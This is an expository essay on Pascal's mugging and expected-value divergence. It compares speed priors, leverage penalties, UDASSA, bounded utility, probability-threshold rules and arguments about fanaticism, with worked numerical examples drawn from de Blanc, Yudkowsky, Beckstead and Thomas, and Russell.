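But a small change to de Blanc's 2007 proof makes the expected advantage of one action over another undefined too. The changed hypotheses produce the enormous utility only if the agent takes the first action, and return 0 for the second. The extra instruction adds a fixed number of bits, so the prior still has a computable lower bound for these hypotheses, and infinitely many of the probability-weighted differences in utility between the two actions have a size of at least 1.

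### Heavens and hells

A program that produces an enormous hell needs only a small change to produce an equally enormous heaven. If reversing the sign of the outcome takes 10 bits, the probabilities of the two programs differ by a factor of at most about 1,000. The heavens may offset the hells in the expected value.

Heavens and hells cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. If each heaven is 99.9% as probable as the corresponding hell, a thousandth of each hell's expected badness remains after subtraction. De Blanc's proof works for any computable function, so we can replace q with 1,000 times q and find infinitely many hells whose probability times badness is at least 1,000. The remaining thousandth of each is at least 1, so the sum still diverges. It also diverges for smaller imbalances, as long as some algorithm can compute a positive lower bound for each one.

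We can build a reference machine on which the match is exact by having the first bit of every program determine the sign of the outcome. Each heaven then has the same weight as its hell, and if we add the weighted outcomes in pairs, the total is zero. But the individual terms don't shrink toward zero, so this total exists only because of the pairing. If we add the terms one at a time, the running total keeps moving away from zero by large amounts and never settles.

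Evidence can also upset the cancellation. If an observation is even slightly more likely in a world that leads to heaven than in one that leads to hell, Bayes' rule changes the ratio of their probabilities. A stranger's threat is evidence of this kind, and so is almost anything else we learn about how our actions affect other people. The cancellation holds only if no evidence ever bears on whether an enormous outcome will be good or bad.

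Some people also deny that heavens and hells are comparable, and might hold that there is a limit to how good a world can be but none to how bad. Under the assumptions of the 2009 theorem, every policy then has an expected utility of minus infinity, including policies that would prevent many of the hells. The calculation gives someone with this view no reason to prefer one of those policies to doing nothing.

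## Changing the prior so that expected value converges

De Blanc's theorem covers every prior that guarantees each program a minimum probability that an algorithm can compute before running the program. To fall outside the theorem, a prior has to make a program less probable the more it does, rather than depend only on the program's length. One proposal makes programs less probable the longer they run. Another lowers the probability that any one person can affect many others, and a third divides each world's probability among the observers in it.

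For any prior that gives infinitely many outcomes positive probability, some measure of badness makes expected badness infinite. We can define the badness of each of these outcomes as 1 divided by its probability, so that each contributes 1 to expected badness and the sum is infinite. Changing the prior therefore helps only if we assume some link between how bad an outcome is and whatever the prior penalizes.

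### Penalizing running time

Schmidhuber (2002) pointed out in *The Speed Prior* that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He proposed a prior that favors fast programs as well as short ones. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) derives this prior from the postulate that all the outputs that take more than t steps to compute should have a total probability of at most about 1/t. His reason is that if a machine computes our world, it probably has limited resources.

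Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a simple version in which a program p has the weight

2^-|p| / t(p),

where t(p) is the number of steps p takes to produce its output. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. This version satisfies the postulate, because programs that run for more than t steps each have a weight below 2^-|p|/t, and Kraft's inequality limits their total to 1/t.

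Schmidhuber's original prior is steeper. Sampling from it starts with tossing a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, the program is allowed 2^i steps. Each time the program reads another bit, a coin toss determines the bit and the remaining time halves. A program of |p| bits that needs t steps must therefore start with a limit of about 2^|p| × t steps, which has a probability of about 1/(2^|p| × t). The tosses must also produce the program's bits, which has a probability of 2^(-|p|), so the program's weight is roughly 2^(-2|p|)/t.

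Now suppose that badness is at most c × t(p) for some constant c. This is reasonable if a program can harm people only by simulating them, since each victim takes at least a certain number of steps. With the simpler weights, expected badness is then at most

Σ (2^-|p| / t(p)) × c × t(p) = c × Σ 2^-|p| ≤ c.

The running times cancel, so a program that simulates 3↑↑↑3 victims has the same upper limit on its contribution to expected value as a program of equal length that simulates three.

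These weights add up to less than 1, so we divide the sum by their total. Once observations have ruled out some programs, we divide by the total for those that remain. The result is still finite, but it may be much larger. Let W be the remaining programs' total weight under the universal prior, and suppose that programs needing at most T steps account for half of it. The speed prior then gives the remaining programs a total weight of at least W/(2T). The sum in the formula is at most cW, so expected badness is at most 2cT, about twice the harm a program could do in the time it takes to compute a world like ours.

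### Why the time penalty escapes the theorem

de Blanc's proof finds programs whose outputs grow faster than any computable lower bound on their weights can shrink. To compute such a bound for the speed prior, we would need an upper limit on the running time of every program that halts, and no algorithm can supply one. If a program's harm is limited by its running time, a program that does busy-beaver amounts of harm must also run for that long, which reduces its weight in proportion.

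The speed prior, for which the theorem fails, is computable, unlike the universal prior. We can find the probability of an output to within 1/t by running each program for t steps, because slower programs have a total weight of at most 1/t. Filan and colleagues prove that their version of the speed prior can be computed in doubly exponential time but not in polynomial time.

The sum converges only because badness is assumed to grow no faster than running time. If badness grows as t^1.01, a program contributes 2^-|p| × t^0.01, and busy-beaver running times make the sum infinite again. A penalty of 1/t² would keep the sum finite for badness up to t², and a steeper penalty can match any other computable rate.

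A time penalty works well only if a program has to simulate every victim. If people count as victims merely because the output mentions them, the program can write their number in up-arrow notation. Printing "10↑↑k" takes roughly as many steps as k has digits, so about t steps are enough for a badness of 10↑↑(10^t). A penalty steep enough to offset this would give practically no weight to a world with a long history like ours. If a program can also name busy beaver numbers without computing them, no computable penalty is steep enough.

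The number of steps also depends on the machine. A machine that updates every cell in a row simultaneously can make about t² updates in t steps, so it might simulate many more than t people. Penalizing steps would then be too weak, and we would have to penalize updates instead. Changing the reference machine can turn a finite expected value into an infinite one under the speed prior, which never happens under the universal prior.

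Worlds that never end cause another problem. Schmidhuber notes that his coin-tossing procedure has an infinite expected running time, because a budget of 2^i steps has probability 2^-i, so each value of i adds 1 to the expected total. A simulated world that harms someone at every step until its time runs out therefore has infinite expected badness too. The bound of c covers only programs that do all their harm before they produce an output.

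### A chance of failure at every step

A steeper penalty comes from supposing that the computation has a 1 in R chance of breaking down at each step. A program that needs t steps then finishes with probability (1 − 1/R)^t, or about e^(-t/R), and its weight is

2^-|p| × e^(-t/R).

The product t × e^(-t/R) has a maximum of R/e, at t = R. If badness is at most c × t, expected badness is therefore at most about 0.37 × c × R, before rescaling the weights. It also stays finite if badness grows as t² or any other fixed power of t. If harm continues until the breakdown, it lasts only R steps on average, so worlds that would otherwise run forever no longer make expected badness infinite.

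We don't know R, however, and the uncertainty can undo much of the improvement. Suppose that R can be anything from 1 upward, with a probability density of 1/R². Averaging e^(-t/R) over these values gives

(1 − e^-t) / t,

which is almost exactly 1/t for large t. This is the speed prior's penalty again, and the expected harm of a never-ending world is infinite. Weitzman's dismal theorem works in much the same way, since uncertainty about one parameter turns a thin tail into a fat one.

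Evidence that the computation is reliable makes R larger. With the same density for R, a computation that has survived T steps has about a 2^-n chance of reaching 2^n × T steps. Schmidhuber similarly gives our universe a probability of at most 2^-n of lasting 2^n times as long as it has so far, unless its early states were much harder to compute than later ones.

### What the time penalty costs

Predictions get somewhat worse. Suppose a program p can compute the first n bits of a record in n^k steps. Its weight for those bits is 2^-|p|/n^k, so the predictor's total logarithmic loss is at most

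|p| + k × log2 n bits,

whereas the universal prior's loss is at most |p|. For a program of 1,000 bits with k = 2, a record of a million bits adds only about 40 bits. Filan and colleagues show that the number of prediction errors on such a record grows at most logarithmically with its length. They also cover random records if a fast algorithm can estimate the probabilities to within a constant factor. A predictor using their prior then has an extra expected loss of at most the order of √(n log n) over n predictions. They left open whether Schmidhuber's original prior does as well on random records.

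The penalty on large worlds is also mild, equivalent to only log2 t extra bits. A history that takes 10^120 steps to compute is penalized by about 399 bits. But the penalty matters when two theories fit the evidence equally well. Suppose the simplest laws that fit our telescope data imply a universe a billion times larger than the part we can see. Computing all of it takes about a billion times as many steps, which adds 30 bits to the penalty. A rival theory in which everything stops just beyond our view becomes more probable if specifying it takes fewer than 30 extra bits, even though no observation could distinguish the two.

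Schmidhuber himself argues that we believe apples fall on planets in other galaxies because a single law of gravity is simpler than separate laws for different places. A time penalty weakens this reasoning whenever an exception to a simple law would save computation. The penalty also makes us underestimate how many people exist beyond our view, which is a problem if those people matter.

In 2003 Schmidhuber predicted from his prior that large-scale quantum computing would not work well, because it would need exponentially growing resources. As far as anyone knows, each additional quantum bit can double the work an ordinary computer needs to do to simulate a quantum computer. A world in which a machine with 300 quantum bits works as intended might therefore have its prior probability reduced by a factor of about 2^300. Quantum theory's success in experiments could outweigh this penalty, which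 is not itself based on those experiments.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty based on influence rather than computation, because any one person is unlikely to have a unique influence over a vast number of others. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this a leverage penalty and works through its consequences.

The penalty comes from counting. Suppose each person's fate depends on at most ten occasions, and at most ten people are responsible on each. There are then at most 100 links between any person and the people who decide that person's fate. In a world with P people there are at most 100 × P links, and anyone who decides the fate of N people uses up N of them. At most 100 × P/N people can be in that position, so a person picked at random has a chance of at most

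100/N

of being one of them.

The number of victims now cancels out of the expected value. If your chance of deciding the fate of N people is at most 100/N, the expected number whose fate you decide is at most 100, whether N is a million or 3↑↑↑3. If the story also takes K bits to specify, it contributes at most 100 × 2^-K, and all such stories together contribute at most 100.

Yudkowsky argues that the prior needs both penalties. With the leverage penalty alone, a threat against 3↑↑↑3 people would contribute about one life to the expected value, a threat against 3↑↑↑3 + 1 people would contribute another, and so on without end. De Blanc's theorem does not apply to the leverage penalty, for the same reason it does not apply to the time penalty. No algorithm can compute in advance how many people an arbitrary program will let you affect.

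Hanson's argument limits only the harm that depends on you. A program in which 3↑↑↑3 people suffer whatever anyone does keeps its full weight, so total expected badness may still be infinite. This may not matter for choosing between actions, since harm that no action can change is the same for all of them. A more awkward gap is that the argument depends on the number of people affected, so it doesn't limit the expected harm from a threat to make a single person suffer 3↑↑↑3 times as intensely as anyone has before.

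### Evidence that cannot convince

The main objection to the leverage penalty is that it makes some beliefs impossible to reach. Suppose a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10^(10^100), in return for five dollars. If you give his claim a prior probability of one in a googolplex, then to believe him you need evidence that is a googolplex times more likely if he is honest than if he isn't. That takes more than 10^100 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimates that the eyes send the brain about a megabit a second after early processing, and says that a century of experience could not provide a likelihood ratio above 10^(10^26).

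Yudkowsky imagines the stranger tearing open the sky to show what he can do. An agent with a leverage penalty may conclude that the stranger has astonishing powers, but it still can't believe that he will save a googolplex of people. Yudkowsky calls such an agent Pascal's Muggle, after the Harry Potter word for people without magic.

His other example is more serious because it involves no stranger. A physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people. Anyone alive today might help or prevent this, so if the equations were true, we would have far too much influence, and the agent has to reject them however well they fit.

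Yudkowsky first replies that the problem doesn't arise for numbers of the size we ordinarily encounter. Suppose the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life, and its fate depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 10^-68, which takes only 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Looking around a room provides that much evidence, because hardly anyone else in such a future would have the same experience.

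In a world with a googolplex of people, you can't identify your position from experience as reliably. A great many people would hallucinate that they were about to save a googolplex of others, and nearly everyone who believed it would be wrong. This is a good reason to distrust the stranger, but a less convincing one to distrust the physicist's equations, which rest on data that anyone can check.

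An agent can still respond to evidence without believing the stranger. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is honest than if he is not. Seeing it raises the probability that he is honest from 1/N to 10^9/N. With N lives at stake, the expected number saved is a billion, before any penalty for complexity. The agent therefore pays, and it would pay just as readily if N were larger. Yudkowsky admits to finding this "a bit suspicious", since the agent pays while practically certain that the money will do no good.

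Yudkowsky would rather admit that his prior was wrong. A person can't work out everything that follows from their assumptions, so strong evidence for something they thought almost impossible is a reason to reconsider how they arrived at the original probability. But if you know that seeing a hole in the sky would raise the probability you give the threat to 1%, and you give the hole itself a one in a trillion chance, then to be consistent you must already give the threat a probability of at least one in 10^14. The threat then dominates your decisions before you have seen any evidence. Yudkowsky accepts the inconsistency and says he would revise his prior only if someone actually showed him the evidence.

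He gives a better answer to a related challenge, which is that it may seem absurd to give any claim a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3, because nobody could make 3↑↑↑3 separate claims and be wrong only once. He answers that we can't raise the probability of every claim to allow for our own mistakes, because there are so many incompatible claims that their probabilities would add up to more than 1.

It may be sensible for a person to revise the prior after a surprise, but then the leverage penalty no longer determines what the person believes, and the bound of 100 lives no longer holds. Yudkowsky could not think of a better prior than one with both penalties, but he described the problem as wide open.

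### Dividing a world's probability among its observers

Yudkowsky also described a kind of reality in which these probabilities would be correct. In it, each world gets an amount of reality that depends on the length of its program, and this amount is divided among all the events in that world. If a world has 3↑↑↑3 equal parts, each part has 1/3↑↑↑3 of that world's reality.

Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA*, which draws on ideas from Wei Dai and others, describes a similar approach. UDASSA combines the universal distribution (another name for the universal prior) with the absolute self-selection assumption. Its basic unit is the observer-moment, a stretch of experience too short for the person to notice any change. Under UDASSA, you should think of your present observer-moment as drawn at random from all observer-moments, with probabilities given by the universal prior.

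Finney suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts. The first part generates a universe, and the second locates one observer in it and outputs what that observer experiences. If the parts are u and l bits long, the program's weight is

2^-(u + l).

The locating parts must also mark their own end, so Kraft's inequality applies to them too. The observer-moments that one universe program leads to therefore have a total weight of at most 2^-u, even if there are infinitely many of them.

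If w(s) is the weight of observer-moment s and U(s) its utility, total value becomes

Σ w(s) × U(s), over all observer-moments s.

If no moment's utility exceeds M in size, the weighted total can't exceed M either, because the weights add up to at most 1. Adding victims to a world spreads its weight among more people without increasing the total weight. The leverage penalty needed a separate argument about how rare influential people are, but here a similar penalty follows from the longer program needed to locate one person among many.

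The sum can still diverge if a single moment can be arbitrarily good or bad. UDASSA therefore assumes a limit on the value of one moment, which seems easier to accept than a limit on the value of a whole world. It also assumes that only experiences matter. Someone who valued forests for their own sake would have to weight each forest by the length of the program that locates it instead of just counting trees.

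### People who are hard to find

Weighting people by program length gives some more weight than others, even when their experiences are identical. Suppose 3↑↑↑3 prisoners with identical experiences are in a row of numbered cells. One program locates a prisoner by reading the cell number in binary, with an extra bit after each digit to indicate whether another follows. Cell 1 then takes 2 bits and cell 1,000,000 takes 40, so suffering in cell 1 counts about 275 billion times as much as the same suffering in cell 1,000,000. With this program, cell 1 has half of the row's total weight, and the first 1,023 cells have 99.9% of it.

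Another locating program could compute the number of cells and then read just enough coin flips to choose one at random. (If the number of cells isn't a power of two, it can repeat some draws.) This gives every prisoner the same weight. The universal prior includes both programs and adds their weights, so the prisoners at the far end of the row together keep a fixed share of the total, but each still has almost no weight compared with the prisoner in cell 1.

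How easy a person is to find also depends on the reference machine and on which programs happen to be shortest. Numbering the cells from the other end would favor different prisoners. Someone standing beside a unique landmark might count for more than an identical person in a crowd. Nobody knows the shortest program that locates any actual person, so in practice we can't calculate these weights.

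Finney says that exact copies count, because each new copy gives programs another way to output the same experience. But copies that are harder to locate add less weight. Equal weights across an infinite population can't add up to 1. That is a good mathematical reason to give them up, but it doesn't morally justify caring less about the prisoner in cell 1,000,000.

The weights also look odd as probabilities. If the prisoners use only the cell-number program and bet on their own location, each should accept even odds on being in cell 1, and all but one would lose. A defender of UDASSA can reply that the winner has as much weight as the losers combined, but this only restates the assumption that the losers would question.

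### One mugging under each prior

Suppose a stranger threatens to kill N people unless you pay him five dollars. His story takes 100 more bits to specify than the explanation that he is lying, and both fit everything you have seen. Under the universal prior, the probability that he is honest is about 2^-100, or 8 × 10^-31. If paying would certainly save his victims, refusing leads to about N × 2^-100 expected deaths.

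Under the speed prior, the ordinary explanation has a running time too. Suppose that our world takes 10^120 steps to compute and each victim takes 10^25 more. The probability that the stranger is honest becomes about

2^-100 × 10^120 / (10^120 + 10^25 × N),

and as N grows, the expected number of deaths levels off at 2^-100 × 10^95, or about 8 × 10^64.

The leverage penalty also applies to both explanations. Suppose you are one of 10^11 people if the stranger is lying. If he is honest, you are the only person deciding the fate of N victims, in a world of 10^11 + N people. By the same calculation, expected deaths level off at 2^-100 × 10^11, or about 8 × 10^-20.

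Suppose locating your present moment in the ordinary world takes 60 bits. Under UDASSA, your weight is then 2^-60 of that world's weight, while all the victims together have at most 2^-100 of it. If each moment is equally bad, their suffering counts at most 2^-40 (about 9 × 10^-13) times as much as yours.

| Prior | 10^9 victims | 10^100 victims | 3↑↑↑3 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 8 × 10^-22 | 8 × 10^69 | practically 3↑↑↑3 |
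| Speed prior | 8 × 10^-22 | 8 × 10^64 | 8 × 10^64 |
| Leverage penalty | 8 × 10^-22 | 8 × 10^-20 | 8 × 10^-20 |
| UDASSA (relative to your own suffering) | at most 9 × 10^-13 | at most 9 × 10^-13 | at most 9 × 10^-13 |

With any of the three repairs, the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number. But under the speed prior you should still pay him, because computing our own world already takes so much time that the time penalty hardly affects threats against fewer than 10^95 people.

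The other two give small answers here only because the ordinary world in the example is small. If that world will contain 10^80 people over its whole history, the leverage penalty levels off at 8 × 10^49 deaths. Under UDASSA, picking one moment evenly out of 10^80 takes about 266 bits, and the limit rises to about 9 × 10^49 times your own suffering. Either figure would fall to around 1 only if the stranger's story were about 166 bits more complex.

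In a world with such a large future, however, five dollars could do a great deal elsewhere. If spending it to reduce the risk of human extinction had one chance in 10^20 of saving 10^80 people, it would save 10^60 lives in expectation, far more than paying the stranger would under the leverage penalty. Yudkowsky similarly says that people in our position should expect to find reasonably likely ways to help very large numbers of others, so they don't need to pursue tiny probabilities.

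## Changing the utility function or the decision rule

The changes to the prior worked only with some further limit on badness. If the utility function itself has a limit, expected value is finite under every prior. Suppose no outcome has a utility above M or below -M. Then

|Σ m(x) × U(x)| ≤ M × Σ m(x) ≤ M,

because the probabilities add up to at most 1. Another approach is to keep utility unbounded and change the rule for choosing, for example by ignoring very small probabilities.

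### Bounded utility

Extreme outcomes can still decide a choice when utility is bounded. Suppose the worst possible outcome would lower utility by one million, and a precaution would remove a one-in-10,000 chance of it but is guaranteed to lower utility by 50. The precaution prevents an expected loss of 1,000,000/10,000 = 100, so it is worth taking, although 9,999 times out of 10,000 it prevents nothing. It stops being worthwhile only when the chance of the worst outcome falls below one in 20,000.

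If badness is bounded at one million units, the worst outcome can offset about 20 extra bits of program length under the universal prior. A story about that outcome that takes 20 more bits than its harmless rival contributes about one unit of expected badness. The mugger's story took 100 more bits than its rival, so it would contribute about 8 × 10^-25 units.

To see what a bound does to large numbers, let the badness of N deaths be

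N / (1 + N/M).

With M = 10^12, the first billion deaths count almost fully, but later ones count for less and less.

| Deaths | Badness | Badness of one more death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^9 | about 10^9 | 0.998 |
| 10^12 | 5 × 10^11 | 0.25 |
| 10^15 | 9.99 × 10^11 | 10^-6 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | practically 10^12 | practically 0 |

The mugger's threat now counts for at most 8 × 10^-19 deaths, and naming more victims doesn't help him. But if the bound M were 10^40, the same threat could count for about 8 billion deaths, and you should pay. A bound stops a mugging only if it is lower than the cost of paying divided by the probability of the mugger's story.

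A low bound leads to strange choices between real disasters. With M = 10^12, 10^13 deaths for certain have a badness of 9.1 × 10^11, while a 90% chance of 10^30 deaths has an expected badness of only 9.0 × 10^11, so minimizing expected badness means taking the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find such risk-seeking especially implausible. They doubt that badness has a limit, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

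An upper bound on utility leads to extreme caution when outcomes are good. In one of their examples, a coin toss gives either 10^10 years of happy life or an hour of misery. A second coin toss gives either 10^80 years of happy life or an hour and one second of misery. If the utility of 10^10 years is close enough to the bound, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years.

If the bound applies to the total value of the universe, what we should do can also depend on distant events we cannot affect. If a vast number of happy people lived long ago in remote galaxies, the total might be so near its limit that ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly raise it.

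Beckstead and Thomas also argue that bounding utility encourages long shots. They imagine a Utopia whose historians have good evidence of a happy past but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. If the evidence is right, total utility is already close to its upper limit, so a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may therefore be better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, than one that helps everyone.

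We also can't be certain that our utility function should be bounded. Suppose you give 99.9% confidence to the function above and 0.1% to the view that N deaths are always N times as bad as one. The weighted average of the two functions is at least N/1,000, which grows without limit as N increases. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if we handle moral uncertainty by taking expected utilities, any confidence in a theory that favors tiny chances of enormous payoffs leads us to favor them too. A defender of bounds has to reject this way of handling moral uncertainty, perhaps on the grounds that the two theories don't use the same units of badness.

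### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended a rule that leaves utility unbounded. We choose a threshold, such as one in a million, treat any outcome with a lower probability as impossible, and calculate expected value from the rest. Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in a 1714 letter that we should neglect very small probabilities. The mugger's story has a probability of 2^-100, which is far below the threshold however many victims he names.

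However, the rule's result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose a dam has a one-in-10,000 chance of bursting and flooding a town, which is well above the threshold. If an engineer lists 1,000 different ways the dam could burst, each with a one-in-ten-million chance, every item on the list is below the threshold and the rule ignores the flood. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Pascal’s Mugging* raises the same objection, that the way we describe a risk would determine whether we may ignore it.

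The problem is worse under the universal prior, because exact histories are very improbable. If we treat exact histories as the outcomes, the rule ignores almost everything that could happen in a world with many random events.

A natural reply is to combine outcomes of similar value before applying the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas develop a version they call tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best. With a threshold of ε, an outcome is in the lower tail if the total probability of outcomes at least that bad is below ε, and in the upper tail if the total probability of outcomes at least that good is below ε. The rule uses the expected value of the outcomes in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties. Listing the ways the dam could burst separately no longer makes a difference, because together they still have a one-in-10,000 chance.

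Tail discounting also gives a finite expected value under the universal prior. For any ε, there is a finite level of badness that a random program exceeds with probability below ε, so the outcomes that remain have a limit. But that limit may be enormous if programs with a total weight above ε lead to 3↑↑↑3 victims.

Tail discounting also has trouble with risks divided among many occasions. Suppose a driver can save a few seconds by taking a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone. Under tail discounting with a threshold of one in a million, the driver should ignore the risk. If drivers take this risk on a hundred million trips, they will kill about ten people on average, and the chance that they kill at least one is 99.995%.

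If we respond by applying the threshold to the whole policy instead of to each trip, the advice to one driver depends on which trips, and whose, we count as part of the same policy. Ordinary expected value doesn't have this problem, because the expected loss from each trip is a ten-millionth of a life whether we consider it alone or with the others.

Probabilities near the threshold also lead to odd advice. Under tail discounting, a probability just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a probability just above it of creating one life. If the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff is still better than any certain payoff, so a mugger with a slightly more believable story would succeed.

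Russell (2021) points out in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that ignoring small probabilities violates the sure-thing principle. Suppose two options are equally good unless some event happens, in which case the first is better. The principle implies that the first is better overall, but a threshold rule treats them as equal if the event is improbable enough. Breaking ties in favor of the first option doesn't help much. If the second option pays one extra cent whenever the event does not happen, there is no tie, and the rule ranks the second option higher however much worse it is when the event happens.

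Any particular threshold also looks arbitrary. The essay *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests that very small probabilities may violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, though it concedes that the cutoff would still be somewhat arbitrary. That assumption might be that we face similar gambles often enough for gains and losses to average out. Someone who takes a one-in-a-million risk every day for 80 years has about a 3% chance of meeting the bad outcome. With a 2^-100 risk, the chance would be practically zero. But a threshold based on repetition depends on how long people live and how many of them take the same gamble.

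Ignoring probabilities below a threshold may also exclude less than supporters hope. Some people reject longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, because they think our chance of improving that future is tiny. Petra Kosonen argues, according to a *Summary* of her working paper, that ignoring small probabilities protects us from cases like Pascal's mugging but does not rule out longtermism. For example, a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing human extinction would be far above a threshold of one in a million.

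### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas describe a series of trades that makes both repairs seem hard to accept. You are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with a probability of 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but the probability that it works is only about 2 × 10^-22.

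Each trade seems like a great improvement. If every trade is an improvement, and betterness is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), then the last ticket is better than the first. Trades like these can turn any certain payoff into an arbitrarily small chance of a larger one.

Accepting this conclusion is called fanaticism. A fanatical theory holds that for any certain good and any probability above zero, some finite payoff at that probability is better than the certain good. Negative fanaticism holds that a certain loss is better than a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. Beckstead and Thomas call fanaticism "recklessness", and they call a theory timid if it rejects one of the trades however large the new payoff is. Every theory must be fanatical, be timid, or deny that betterness is transitive.

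An expected-utility theory is fanatical exactly when utility has no upper limit. Risk aversion doesn't change this unless it limits utility. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, for instance, replaces a probability p with a positive weight r(p), but r(p) times a large enough utility still exceeds any given value.

Timidity is harder to defend over a series of trades than in a single one. Suppose a timid theory holds that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number. We start with the 10% chance and change the plan so that when it succeeds, it saves 10,000 lives 99 times out of 100 and 999 lives the other time. We then repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. Each change seems clearly worthwhile, because it loses at most one life and usually saves ten times as many. After 1,000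 changes, the smaller number is zero. The plan now has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives, which the theory counts as no better than the original plan.

### Lives that we cannot affect

Another argument for fanaticism starts from lives that exist whatever we choose. It assumes that an option is better if it stochastically dominates the other, which almost everyone accepts. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every possible result, it is at least as likely to give a result that good or better, and for some result it is more likely to. The argument also assumes separability, which means that adding the same unaffected lives to both options never changes which is better.

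Suppose a safe option saves one life, and a gamble has a 10% chance of saving 11. A distant galaxy has no lives if the gamble would pay off. Otherwise it has between 1 and 10 lives, with each number equally likely. Counting the lives in both places gives the following probabilities.

| Total lives | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 2 to 10 | 9% for each number | 9% for each number |
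| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble dominates, so it is better when we include the distant lives. By separability, it is also better without them. The same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000,001 lives, and for any smaller chance of saving enough lives. Russell proves a general theorem of this kind, simplifying an earlier argument by Beckstead and Thomas.

But Russell also shows that separability and stochastic dominance contradict each other if only the number of happy lives matters. His proof, adapted from Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues, uses the St. Petersburg gamble. Lottery W creates 2^n happy lives if a coin first lands heads on flip n. Each n has probability 2^-n and so adds 1 to the expected number of lives, which is therefore infinite. One extra coin determines the results of two other lotteries, X and Y.

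| Extra coin | W | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2^n | 1 | 2^(n+1) − 1 | 2^(n+1) |
| Tails | 2^n | 2^(n+1) − 1 | 1 | 2^(n+1) |

Lottery X creates 1 life with a probability of 1/2, 3 lives with 1/4, 7 lives with 1/8, and so on. W creates one more life than X at each probability, so W dominates X. W also dominates Y for the same reason. By separability, W here and another copy of W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But each arrangement always creates exactly 2^(n+1) lives.

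We could restrict separability to options with finitely many possible results, and the argument for fanaticism would still work. Russell suspects that any reason to accept the restricted principle would also support the full one. This is a strong objection, since separability was attractive because distant lives seemed irrelevant to our choices, and the example shows that they are sometimes relevant.

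### Wilkinson's argument and Russell's reply

Hayden Wilkinson's argument, which Russell sets out in detail, is about learning. If fanaticism is false, then some risky gamble is not better than some safe option by itself, but dominates it once we include some independent uncertainty about the rest of the world. Wilkinson's example of such uncertainty is how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley.

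If archaeologists then removed the uncertainty, their findings would be a fixed background to both options, and Wilkinson assumes that a fixed background doesn't affect which is better. So you would conclude that the gamble isn't better, whatever they found. You know this before the research, yet at that point you have to say that the gamble is better. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

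Wilkinson's argument relies on a reflection principle, which says that if one option is not better than another given each possible answer to a question, then it isn't better before we know the answer. Russell proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism, so Wilkinson's premises contradict each other.

The proof uses the fact that a fanatical theory values some gambles above every result they can have. It compares two independent gambles of this kind, with the second slightly improved so that it stochastically dominates the first, which implies that the second is better. But once we learn the second gamble's result, whatever it is, we have a finite payoff that is worse than still having the first gamble to play. The reflection principle therefore implies that the second gamble is not better than the first, which is a contradiction.

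The sure-thing principle is weaker, because it applies only to questions with finitely many answers. Russell shows that this principle implies fanaticism about gains or about losses when combined with stochastic dominance, indifference to a fixed background, and some assumptions about comparing and offsetting outcomes.

A theory whose utility function has an upper bound can still be fanatical about losses. Suppose n happy lives have a utility of -2^-n, which is always between -1 and 0. Adding k happy lives to every outcome multiplies all expected utilities by 2^-k, so the ranking of options stays the same. But if miserable lives count as negative, a world with n = -100 has a utility of -2^100, and there is no limit to how low utility can go.

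### What fanaticism costs

Beckstead and Thomas show that under any fanatical theory, some gamble is better than every one of its possible outcomes. The gamble is built from a series of growing payoffs. The second is so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than getting the first for certain, the third is so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. A gamble with a 1/2 chance of the second payoff, a 1/4 chance of the third, and so on is then better than any payoff it can give. Someone who accepted the theory and held a ticket for this gamble would refuse to swap it for any of the prizes, even though the ticket can only win one of them.

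Paul Christiano's impossibility results for unbounded utilities concern the same kind of conflict. A short argument shows that the trouble doesn't come from multiplying probabilities by utilities. Suppose there are better and better outcomes X1, X2, X3 and so on, and a worse outcome X0. A fair coin toss between X0 and the next outcome in the series is always better than having the current one for certain. Let G be the gamble

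1/2 chance of X1, 1/4 chance of X2, 1/8 chance of X3, ...

If we replace each outcome in G with the better coin toss, the new gamble should be better than G. It gives X0 with a probability of 1/2, X2 with 1/4, X3 with 1/8, and so on. But that is G with X1 replaced by the worse outcome X0, so the new gamble should also be worse than G.

To avoid this problem, we have to deny either that such a series of outcomes exists, which means accepting a limit on value, or that improving every result of a gamble always improves the gamble. Defenders of unbounded utility usually restrict that principle to gambles with finitely many possible results, but under the universal prior almost every choice is a gamble with infinitely many.

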